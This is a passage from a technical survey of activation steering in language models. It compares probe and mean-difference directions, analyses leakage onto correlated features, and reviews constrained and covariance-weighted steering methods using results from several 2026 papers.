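They measured side effects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, averaged over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The budget was the divergence that Δμ caused when the push was 10% as long as the activation, or 1% in Gemma, whose activations are much longer. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at the budget. Directions that change predictions on neutral text more were therefore compared at shorter pushes. The budgets were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats,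 the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering. Probing was most accurate near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC at the mean difference was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

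The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the probe at λ = τ had 21% of the mean difference's effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, and no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better on texts not used to choose it.

Gemma's mean difference is the clearest example of the split between probing and steering. It was not much better than guessing as a probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.596, but steering with it raised the correct answer's margin by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.60 in Qwen and well above the 0.33 in LLaMA.

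The best steering direction was at 3τ or beyond for every budget tested, from a quarter to four times the original. Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using a coarser grid of λ, and found the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference hardly steered. They also tried rotating the activation towards the direction instead of adding a vector. In the four cases where rotation could reach the budget, the best steering directions were again closer to the mean difference.

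The gap was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on 4,000 trivia questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised the share of abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, and the probe raised it by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. Reusing a probe for steering may therefore lose most of the effect or almost none of it, depending on the concept and the model.

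### Predicting the effect from angles

Sadeghi and Becker could predict much of the steering curve without measuring it. Suppose that behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along Δμ. If S(λ) is the steering effect of w_λ at the budget, and a_λ is the strength that reaches the budget, then

S(λ) / S(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) cos(w_λ, Δμ).

The first factor on the right is the length of a push along w_λ relative to a push along Δμ that causes the same disturbance. The cosine is the fraction of the push along w_λ that contributes to the effect. At the probe end, the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for the same disturbance, but the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, so the predicted effect was well below that of Δμ. The table gives predicted and measured effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

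| Concept and model | Predicted at τ, 10τ and 100τ | Measured at τ, 10τ and 100τ |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.38, 0.74, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.74, 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33, 0.79, 1.11 | 0.25, 0.80, 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33, 0.53, 0.58 | 0.64, 1.07, 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.59, 0.93, 1.12 | 0.76, 1.21, 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63, 1.03, 1.19 | 0.79, 1.42, 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57, 0.83, 0.86 | 1.00, 1.27, 1.16 |

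Across the whole family, the correlation between the predicted and measured curves is between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model and concept. A high correlation is fairly easy to get, because both curves start low at the probe end and rise towards the mean difference. Matching the actual values is harder. The formula matches them well for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen when λ is at least 10τ, but its predictions for both models are too high at λ = τ.

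Sadeghi and Becker identify two cases in which the predictions are too low. The first is sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where intermediate directions steer better than their angles would suggest, so part of the push perpendicular to Δμ must also change the behaviour. The second is Gemma, where the predictions are too low for both concepts and nearly the whole family of directions. Gemma's Δμ has a large component that neither helps to classify texts nor changes behaviour, and this component lowers the cosine between Δμ and every useful direction.

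The formula can also test how later layers read truthfulness, though Sadeghi and Becker don't use it for this. Assuming that only the component along Δμ matters is the same as assuming that the readout points along Δμ. If the readout instead pointed along the best probe, a push of a given length would work best along the probe, and the same push along Δμ would have only cos φ times as much effect, where φ is again the angle between them. With cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and a probe push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, the probe would then have steered roughly three to six times as strongly as the mean difference. For truthfulness, it steered only 0.21 to 0.64 times as strongly, so the later layers in these models do not seem to read truthfulness the way the best probe does.

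Two problems weaken this inference. First, Sadeghi and Becker estimated each covariance from fewer texts than the activation has coordinates, so part of the probe's direction is noise, which adds to the vector's length without contributing to steering. In LLaMA and Qwen, though, the estimated probe would have to be nearly perpendicular to the ideal one for noise alone to explain the result. Second, the truthfulness probe reads the last token of an answer, while steering starts at the end of the prompt, where the model may hold different information.

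### Matching the texts

The sentiment results depended on which texts the directions came from. In the main experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control that computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they used one question-and-answer format throughout and removed an instruction from the steering prompt. The table again gives effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect, with the original texts first and the matched texts second.

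| Concept and model | Probe at λ = τ | Best intermediate direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

For sentiment, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The probe at λ = τ also became a much weaker steering vector, as it had been for truthfulness. One possible explanation is that a mean difference from long reviews contains features that short prompts lack, and mild whitening removes some of them. The control doesn't establish this, because it also shortened the texts, which made the probes slightly less accurate.

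Truthfulness in Gemma gave the opposite result. With matched texts, the probe at λ = τ steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, and the best intermediate direction steered 87% more strongly. This was mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats without the instruction, while the effect of the probe at λ = τ fell only from about 0.36 to 0.25 nats. Even here, the best steering directions were at λ = 3τ to 10τ, above the 0.3τ to τ that gave the best probes.

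In every case in these controls, the best direction for steering was less whitened than the best direction for probing. The difference varied with the concept, the model and even the wording of the prompt. A partly whitened direction sometimes steered much better than the mean difference, so the controls don't support always steering with the mean difference. Anyone with enough data to sweep λ for steering should do so, and should compute the directions from the same kind of text they use for steering.

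### Moving directions between models

A filter and a pattern should also behave differently when moved between models, so Sadeghi and Becker transferred each by its own rule, using linear maps fitted on neutral text.

When transferred to the second model, probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of its own mean difference. This gap doesn't prove that steering directions are less universal, because the two percentages measure different things and the maps fitted the labelled texts less well than neutral text.

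A more direct test is to transfer a mean difference between models by the wrong rule, the one for probes. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean difference to LLaMA and Qwen as a steering vector, it kept 62% to 81% of the normal effect. Transferring it as a probe left almost no effect, between −13% and 7%. The rule for steering vectors gave stronger steering in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept. This supports the distinction between displacements and readouts that the leakage formulas depend on.

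### Concepts that can be read but not steered

Choosing a better direction may not help if the model has no suitable readout. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and may have to backtrack from dead ends. They then looked for a direction for "this reasoning is correct".

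Nwadike and colleagues found that linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. But steering with either the probe weights or the mean difference didn't reliably improve the answers. In one test on 256 problems, the mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four. Adding the probe weights to all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. They also optimised a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely, which corrected five and spoiled three.

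These counts are too small to rank the methods, and a model this small may not represent larger ones. But the optimised vector failed, which suggests that the choice between a filter and a pattern wasn't the problem. The same direction can shift sentiment in every review, whereas a correct solution needs different arithmetic for each puzzle. The probe may have detected a consequence of good reasoning that later layers don't use to produce more good reasoning.

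### What remains untested

Good evidence supports the first of the five predictions, that the best direction for reading differs from the best direction for steering. Wu and colleagues found directions that were equally good for detection but very unequal for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found, in three model families, that the best directions for reading and steering differed when the side effect was held fixed.

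The predictions about leakage are harder to judge, because none of these experiments measured how steering one concept changed another specific concept. A KL budget on neutral text can't substitute for that measurement. It combines every change in the model's predictions into one number, so a small shift in formality looks the same as a small shift in topic. It also can't show whether formality went up or down, because KL divergence is never negative.

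The closest evidence is in the last row of the table from Marks and Tegmark, who computed the directions from texts labelled as likely or unlikely but measured their effect on judgements of truth. In the smaller model, the mean difference had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, while the probe weights had only 0.05 and 0.08. The strong effect of the mean difference fits the second prediction, that it also changes correlated features. The probe weights' effects were all positive, so they showed no sign of the reversal in the third prediction. But Marks and Tegmark didn't measure how much each direction changed likelihood itself, so we can't calculate the leakage. Truth and likelihood were also correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, and the model may have judged truth by likelihood.

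The third prediction also assumes that later layers decode features almost exactly. With little noise, exact decoding would make the readout of truthfulness point nearly along the best probe. The steering results from Sadeghi and Becker are evidence against this but don't rule out a reversal, because the sign depends on the readout of the other feature, which they didn't measure.

A direct test would need texts labeled separately for truthfulness and formality. A researcher would steer with the mean difference and the whitened direction, adjust the strengths until both raised truthfulness by the same amount, and then score the formality of the answers. In the two-feature example, the sign of the whitened direction's leakage depends on how later layers read the activations, so the formality scores would also help distinguish exact decoding from reading along the patterns. Repeating the test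 with balanced labels would show how much of the leakage comes from the training texts and how much from overlapping patterns in the model.

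## Protecting features that can be named

Besides measuring leakage, a researcher can use labels for formality to balance the training texts, estimate the truthfulness pattern by regression, or constrain the push so that formality doesn't change. These methods protect only the features that the researcher has labeled.

It isn't always obvious which features need protection. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a happiness vector that led a model to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. To find the hidden components of a steering vector, they match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. They then steer with each decoder direction and have a language model describe the effect.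 In a vector computed from unsafe and safe answers, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour selectively. A researcher could use a similar search to decide which features to label.

### Balancing the texts

In the two-feature example, 750 of the 1,000 texts are either true and formal or false and casual. The simplest way to balance the four label combinations is to discard texts until each has 125, which leaves 500. It is better to keep every text and weight the combinations equally. If the noise is the same in each combination, this estimates the truthfulness pattern as precisely as 750 balanced texts would, and so does a joint regression on both labels. At a correlation of 0.98, discarding leaves only 20 texts, while weighting or regression is as precise as using about 40 balanced texts.

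Regression works better with many features. Five binary features make 32 groups, some of which will probably be empty, but regression requires estimating only five patterns. However, it assumes that the features' effects add up, so that truthfulness shifts the activation by the same vector in formal and casual texts.

No method can separate features that always occur together in the data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots training examples by warmth and sycophancy, and hardly any are warm without being sycophantic. Someone would have to write more examples that are warm but not sycophantic before a regression could separate the two.

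### A planted topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how topic imbalance affects steering. They took ten concepts from AXBENCH, sorted the texts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic. Their basic steering direction was the average activation for a concept minus the mean of all the class averages. This differs slightly from Δμ, which has a single comparison group, but an unbalanced topic can enter both in the same way.

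The skewed topic cut the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The steering direction now had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Subtracting the component along the topic direction, which requires topic labels, raised the score to 0.583.

Xenos and colleagues' own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, came close to this without topic labels, although it needs labelled texts for several other concepts. It measures every activation from the mean of the class averages. S_t is the average of hhᵀ over the target class, and S̄ is the same quantity averaged over the other classes. The method takes the eigenvectors of

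S_t − rS̄

with the largest eigenvalues, where r sets the penalty, and projects the steering direction onto them. It therefore keeps directions along which the target class spreads out or stands apart more than the other classes do. A topic that varies widely within the other classes incurs a large penalty, and the projection removes most of it. With the skewed texts, the projected direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic and scored 0.543, a loss of 12% from its score with balanced texts.

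This clearly supports the second prediction, that a mean difference also picks up correlated features, as far as the vector itself is concerned. The evidence about behaviour is less direct, because the score combines concept, relevance and fluency and doesn't measure how often the steered model drifted onto the planted topic. Some of the loss may have occurred simply because most of the push was along the topic direction, which left little for the concept.

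The projection also helped without a planted topic. In Gemma-2-9B, the plain mean difference scored 0.48 on AXBENCH. The new method scored 0.70 with the same setting for every concept and 0.84 with settings tuned to each concept. It can still miss a confound that doesn't vary in the comparison texts. If all the target texts were in French and all the comparison texts in English, the method would barely penalize language and would leave it in the steering vector.

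### Several constraints at once

Balanced data give the correct pattern, but adding that pattern to the activations can still cause leakage if later layers read along the patterns. A researcher who knows the readouts can prevent this leakage with additional constraints.

Capon's beamformer has one constraint, which protects the target. In 1972 Frost published an adaptive algorithm that handles several linear constraints:

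minimise wᵀRw subject to Cᵀw = f.

Each column of C is a source's pattern, and the matching entry of f is the strength at which the filter must pass that source. Capon's derivation carries over, with a list ν of multipliers in place of one. It gives Rw = Cν, and substituting w = R⁻¹Cν into the constraints gives ν, and so

w = R⁻¹C(CᵀR⁻¹C)⁻¹f.

With f = (1, 0), the filter passes truthfulness at full strength and blocks formality completely. It can't use formality to cancel part of the truthfulness signal, which Capon's filter did when the labels were correlated. Each constraint uses one degree of freedom, so in the two-coordinate example the two constraints fully determine the filter, which is (1, −0.75).

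For steering, let the columns of B be readouts and let t list the wanted changes, with 1 for the target and 0 for each protected feature. The shortest push that achieves them solves

minimise δᵀδ subject to Bᵀδ = t,

and the same steps give

δ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹t.

This is the zero-forcing direction, perpendicular to every protected readout and scaled to raise the target by one unit. Engineers also call the radio version null-steering, because it places a null in the direction of each receiver they want to avoid. The entries of t can be values other than 0 and 1, so a developer could allow formality to rise by 0.2. A developer can also replace the implicit identity matrix in δᵀδ with a cost matrix to limit changes that no constraint covers.

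### Correcting four value directions

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used this formula with steering directions in place of readouts. They steered answers about climate change towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. For each value, they ran the model on the same 1,255 questions with a persona that held the value and with a neutral prompt, then averaged the difference in activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between the four directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, although the paper's main text gives 0.70 to 0.85. About three-quarters of the directions' total variance lay along one shared component, which they interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated.

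Let the columns of D be the four directions at unit length. Their Gram matrix, G = DᵀD, lists every cosine. If w is the list of requested emphases, the usual method adds Dw, whose projections on the four directions are Gw. Pan and colleagues add

DG⁻¹w,

whose projections are exactly w.

Suppose there are only two directions, with a cosine of 0.7. Adding the first by itself gives a projection of 1 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The inverse Gram matrix replaces the coefficients 1 and 0 with

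1/(1 − 0.7²) = 1.96 and −0.7/(1 − 0.7²) = −1.37.

The push now has a projection of 1.96 − 1.37 × 0.7 = 1 on the first direction and 1.96 × 0.7 − 1.37 = 0 on the second. It is √1.96 = 1.4 times as long as before.

The correction also affects steering toward two traits at once. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. Adding the first pair at full strength gives a projection of 0.55 on each direction, while adding the second pair gives 1.46. Inverting the Gram matrix would bring all four projections to 1.

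Pan and colleagues tested the correction on 200 questions. A language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which emphasized each value more. Ties counted as half a win for the steered answer, so a win rate of 50% means no change on balance. The net steering effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three.

| Directions | Target value | Other values | Net steering effect |
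|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Mean differences, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Probe weights, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, but mostly by pushing the other values below 50%. The uncorrected directions had left them almost unchanged on average. If the aim is to leave the other values alone, this is a new side effect, even though it raises the net effect. One possible explanation is that answers were limited to 256 tokens, so more text about one value left less room for the others. Another is that the correction subtracted too much.

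In a smaller sweep on 20 questions, the rate for the other values at the same nominal strength was about 64% without the correction and 63% with it. At the highest strength, the correction lowered the rate from 63% to 47%, which is much closer to no change. The two experiments therefore give conflicting evidence about whether the uncorrected vectors had a side effect to remove.

The probe directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosines of at most 0.21. If overlap between steering vectors determined leakage, the probe directions should have affected the other values much less than the mean differences did, but the two sets gave almost identical results. This isn't a clean comparison of filters with patterns, because the probes learned to detect whether a question involves a value, while the mean differences came from prompts that told the model to emphasise it.

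Longer pushes may also explain some of the gain. The published cosines imply that the corrected vectors are 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones, depending on the value. Pan and colleagues ran both at a nominal strength of 26, and it's unclear from the paper whether they rescaled the corrected vectors. If they didn't, it would be fairer to compare the corrected vectors with uncorrected ones at a higher strength. In the small sweep, corrected vectors had a net effect of 10.4% at strength 26, against 11.7% for uncorrected ones at 45. Corrected vectors at strength 20 had a net effect of 13.3%, against 7.1% for uncorrected ones at 35. Neither difference is reliable, because the sweep used only 20 questions.

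The correction also raised the net effect from 1.0% to 3.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.5% to 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 2.5% to 14.2% for a separate set of values in medical ethics. In a blind test of 240 comparisons, people chose the steered answer as placing more emphasis on the target in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. But asking the model to emphasise a value had a net effect of 16.9%, not significantly different from the corrected vectors' 14.0%. Combining the request with corrected steering at half strength raised the net effect to 27.7%.

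### Zero projection and zero side effect

The inverse Gram matrix guarantees that the push has no projection on the other steering directions. This prevents side effects only if the model reads the other features along those directions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that later layers are nonlinear, but the push can still cause side effects even in a completely linear model.

In the two-feature example, the mean difference is proportional to (1.3, 0.4) for truthfulness and (1.1, 0.8) for formality. Correcting the first against the second gives a push along (0.8, −1.1). A researcher who has removed the correlation by regression would instead correct a₁ against a₂ and get a push along (0.8, −0.6).

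| How the push is computed | Leakage with exact decoders | Leakage with readouts along the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Mean differences, corrected with their Gram matrix | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Pattern from joint regression | 0 | +0.60 |
| Patterns, corrected with their Gram matrix | −0.60 | 0 |
| Mean differences, corrected with measured responses | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the mean differences reverses the leakage under both assumptions about later layers. The formality direction contains half the truthfulness pattern, so a push that raises truthfulness and has no projection on that direction must lower formality. Correcting the patterns removes the leakage completely if later layers read along them. If later layers decode exactly, the uncorrected push has no leakage, and the correction introduces a leakage of −0.60 because it converts the patterns into filters.

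The method in the last row doesn't depend on how later layers read the activations. The researcher pushes slightly along each mean difference, measures how much both features change, and solves for the coefficients that change only the target. With exact decoders, the first push changes truthfulness and formality by 1 and 0.5, and the second changes them by 0.5 and 1. The solution is 1.33 times the first mean difference minus 0.67 times the second, which is (1, 0). For small pushes, this is the constrained formula with the model's actual readouts instead of assumed ones.

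Pan and colleagues tried to measure these responses. A language model graded the steered answers on a ten-point scale, and the grades changed by only about 0.01 on average per unit of push. The standard deviation across questions was nearly twelve times that average. A fuller correction that used these measurements produced coefficients in the millions. A finer measure, such as the log-probability differences that Sadeghi and Becker used, might work better because it can detect shifts too small to change the wording of an answer.

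### Perpendicular vectors and coupled behaviours

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested perpendicular steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models up and down each trait and had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. In the Llama model, the original openness vector changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. After they made all the vectors exactly perpendicular, the changes were 2.9 and −3.0. The largest side effect, averaged over the five vectors, fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points, and the answers became less fluent.

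Their method is weaker than a null constraint, however. It replaces the original vectors with the closest mutually perpendicular set, DG^(−1/2), but each new vector can still overlap with the other original vectors. When two original directions have a cosine of 0.7, a push along one new vector projects onto the other original direction 41% as strongly as onto its own. This overlap could cause some of the remaining side effects.

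In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Adding a vector for the first habit also produced the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters. After they subtracted the vector's component along the second habit's original mean-difference direction, the rates still reached 70%, 80% and 60%. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, so the small differences mean little. In a model not trained on the documents, the original vectors never produced the second habit.

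The model had apparently learned to infer one behaviour from the other. If later layers compute the second behaviour partly from the first, the second's real readout includes part of the first's. The second behaviour's mean difference can miss this dependence, but a measured response would include it. If the two readouts were exactly parallel, no push at that layer could change one behaviour without changing the other.

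Vectors that are nearly perpendicular from the start can have the same problem. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, whose cosines with one another were at most 0.086. Their effects on behaviour still overlapped, mostly along a single dimension, how independently the model acted. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes similar cross-effects to subspaces that several behaviours share. The evidence consistently indicates that a low cosine between steering vectors is not a reliable sign that the behaviours are independent.

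### When constraints do harm

The number of constraints matters less than their directions. If 100 protected readouts point in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, about 99% of the target readout's length remains after removing its components along them. Features that people name together are usually more closely related. When Pan and colleagues increased the number of values from four to twelve, the ratio of the Gram matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest rose from 24 to 330. The correction still raised the average net effect from 6.0% to 17.8% with twelve values, but it didn't make the effect positive for every target. With eight values, the net effect for the target "accuracy" rose from −33.4% to only −3.7%.

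Nearly collinear directions also magnify estimation errors. A push perpendicular to the estimated protected readout isn't quite perpendicular to the real one. If the estimate is off by 10 degrees and the real readout has unit length, the leakage can reach 0.24 when the target and protected readouts have a cosine of 0.7, and 0.56 when the cosine is 0.95. The leakage is larger in the second case because the push is more than twice as long.

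Some constraints conflict with the request. Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on technology and future ethics with no change in the other two values. The correction made the net effect slightly worse, −1.25% compared with +0.50% without it. They attribute this to the cosine of 0.76 between the two requested directions. But their Gram matrix gives both requested directions positive coefficients, about 1.1 and 1.8, and the coefficient largest in magnitude is −2.1, on social justice. Social justice has cosines of 0.77 and 0.87 with the two requested values, so holding its projection at zero removes much of both requested directions.

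Pan and colleagues suggest softening the constraint by replacing G⁻¹ with (G + βI)⁻¹, which is diagonal loading again. For a request to emphasise only social justice, β = 0.1 cuts the length of the coefficient vector from 5.9 to 3.3, but it raises the projection on future ethics from zero to 23% of the projection on the target. They haven't tested whether choosing β for each request improves the answers.

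A developer should also ask whether a side effect is part of the intended change. A model that becomes more truthful may have to say "I don't know" more often, so holding that rate fixed would force it to keep guessing. Formality is a better feature to protect, because a model can become more truthful without becoming more formal.

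## Limiting side effects on features that cannot be named

A steering vector for truthfulness might also change the length of an answer, its language, or hundreds of features that nobody has labelled. Constraints can only protect labelled features. A researcher can protect the others with a penalty matrix estimated from unlabelled text or calculated from the model's weights, but it is hard to decide which matrix to use.

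### The cost-matrix rule

Let r be a readout of the target feature and c the wanted change in it. The cheapest push solves

minimise δᵀMδ subject to rᵀδ = c.

A Lagrange multiplier gives the solution, as it did for Capon's beamformer:

δ = c M⁻¹r / (rᵀM⁻¹r).

The direction of δ is M⁻¹r, and the least-leakage formula is the case where M is a sum over named readouts. If M is the identity, it penalizes all directions equally and δ points along r. The choice of r matters as much as the choice of M, although *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which writes steering in the same form, says that which M to use "is the entire question".

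### The covariance and its inverse

There are two plausible ways to build M from the covariance Σ of the activations. The first assumes that high-variance directions carry the features the model uses most, so it penalizes movement along them more heavily, giving M = Σ and δ ∝ Σ⁻¹r. The second assumes that the model works best on activations like those it normally produces, so it penalizes movement along low-variance directions more heavily, giving M = Σ⁻¹ and δ ∝ Σr. The second penalty, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the size of δ in standard deviations.

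These two rules change a direction in opposite ways. Suppose r is the whitened probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Setting M = Σ whitens r a second time, while setting M = Σ⁻¹ undoes the whitening and returns the mean difference Δμ, just as converting a filter to a pattern does.

In the two-feature example, the activations have variance 2.5 along (0.89, 0.45) and 0.3 along the perpendicular direction. A push of length one along the high-variance axis has a penalty of 2.5 if M = Σ and 0.4 if M = Σ⁻¹. Along the other axis, the penalty is 0.3 if M = Σ and 3.3 if M = Σ⁻¹. The table shows the results for the whitened probe, w = (0.81, −0.43), as the target readout.

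| Cost matrix | Push | Leakage with exact decoders | Leakage with readouts along the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ | Σ⁻¹w, along (0.52, −0.85) | −0.92 | −0.71 |
| Identity | w, along (0.89, −0.46) | −0.47 | +0.18 |
| Σ⁻¹ | Σw, along (0.96, 0.29) | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ | depends on the readouts | +0.18 | −0.47 |

The cost matrix in the last row contains the model's actual readouts, but some leakage remains because the probe is contaminated. With exact decoders, w equals 0.81r₁ + 0.15r₂, so part of the probe's score comes from formality, and raising formality a little raises the score with little penalty. If the target were r₁ itself, the leakage would be zero under both assumptions.

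The linear model also shows when each covariance rule is right. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, feature j has variance σⱼ², there is no noise, and there are as many features as coordinates. Then

δᵀΣδ = σ₁²(a₁ᵀδ)² + σ₂²(a₂ᵀδ)² + …

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (r₁ᵀδ)²/σ₁² + (r₂ᵀδ)²/σ₂² + …

where each aⱼ is a pattern and each rⱼ the matching exact decoder. So M = Σ adds up the side effects in a model that reads along its patterns, and gives more weight to features that vary more. M = Σ⁻¹ adds up the side effects in a model that decodes exactly, with each one measured in that feature's own standard deviations. The disagreement between the two whitenings is the earlier disagreement about readouts in another form. This derivation is an extension of the linear model and doesn't come from the steering papers.

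Setting M = Σ⁻¹ keeps edits within normal variation, so it also preserves the correlations between features, including any that a developer wants to break. For Gaussian activations, the resulting direction Σw points along the average change in h that accompanies a higher probe score. If true texts tend to be formal, steering toward truth along Σw also steers toward formality.

Another reason to distrust M = Σ, unrelated to readouts, is that the push it gives depends on the choice of units. Changing the units of the second coordinate in the earlier "type mismatch" example doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but recomputing Σ⁻¹w in units one-tenth the size changes its leakage with exact decoders from −0.92 to −0.01. With M = Σ⁻¹, the push is physically the same in any units. This objection isn't decisive, because a network's normalisation layers treat its coordinates alike, so the units of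 an activation aren't completely arbitrary.

### COAST

Nguyen and colleagues chose the version with M = Σ. Their method, COAST (collateral-damage minimizing activation steering), replaces the activation h with a new activation x that solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α.

They first scale h and d to unit length, and afterwards restore the activation's original length. The direction d is a mean difference, and α sets how closely x must align with it. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Because this is the second moment rather than the covariance, it also penalizes movement along the average activation.

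Without the constraint on length, the solution would be a push along Σ⁻¹d. If the web text and the labelled texts had the same covariance, this would be the whitened direction, in other words the best probe. The objective therefore recommends something close to adding probe weights, which steered worse than the mean difference in most of the comparisons at a fixed side effect. The length constraint softens this. Nguyen and colleagues show that the exact solution is

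x = (Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σh − ηd),

with κ and η chosen to satisfy the two constraints. The term κI has the same form as diagonal loading, although here the required length determines κ.

In their experiments, they rotated h towards d until it reached the required alignment, then took one gradient step to lower the cost, instead of computing this solution. They scaled Σ so that its largest eigenvalue was 1 and used a step size of 0.3. Ignoring the correction that maintains the constraints, this step reduces movement along each axis in proportion to its variance, by 60% along the top axis but only 0.6% along an axis with 1% of the top variance. COAST as tested is therefore rotation with a correction to a few high-variance directions.

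COAST reduces to rotation alone when it penalizes all directions equally, so rotation alone is the natural comparison. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering by how often it changed the models' refusal behaviour, and side effects by accuracy on six short tests of reasoning and knowledge. The table gives averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, rotation → COAST | Accuracy, rotation → COAST |
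|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% → 52.13% | 65.95% → 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% → 54.76% | 60.10% → 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% → 6.93% | 71.41% → 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% → 19.48% | 71.88% → 72.17% |

The largest gain in steering was two percentage points, and one model got slightly worse on both measures. Each of the six tests has 100 questions, so a difference of 0.3 points in average accuracy is about two questions out of 600. Where rotation did better, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the gradient step.

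With COAST, accuracy is up to 20 points higher than with plain addition at the same steering success. But rotation without the cost matrix performs nearly as well as COAST, so most of that advantage probably comes from two properties the methods share. Both preserve the activation's length and steer less at tokens whose activations have little to do with d.

The paper's other evidence is that, for Qwen2.5-14B, the penalty (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of the six tests. Each data point was either COAST or plain addition at one strength. Doubling a push quadruples its penalty under any fixed matrix, and stronger steering generally does more damage, so replacing Σ with the identity matrix might have produced a similar correlation. To test Σ itself, a researcher would have to compare pushes of equal length in different directions and check whether those with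 a higher penalty reduce accuracy more.

### Pricing changes in the output

Instead of guessing how later layers use an activation, a researcher can measure how much a push changes the model's predictions. At the final layer the calculation is short. The probability of token y is exp(γ_yᵀh − A(h)), where A(h) is the logarithm of the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after a push is then

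KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − δᵀ∇A(h) ≈ ½ δᵀCov(γ)δ,

because the second derivative of A is Cov(γ), the weighted covariance of the token vectors described earlier. Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information. With M = Cov(γ), the cost-matrix rule minimises the KL divergence to second order.

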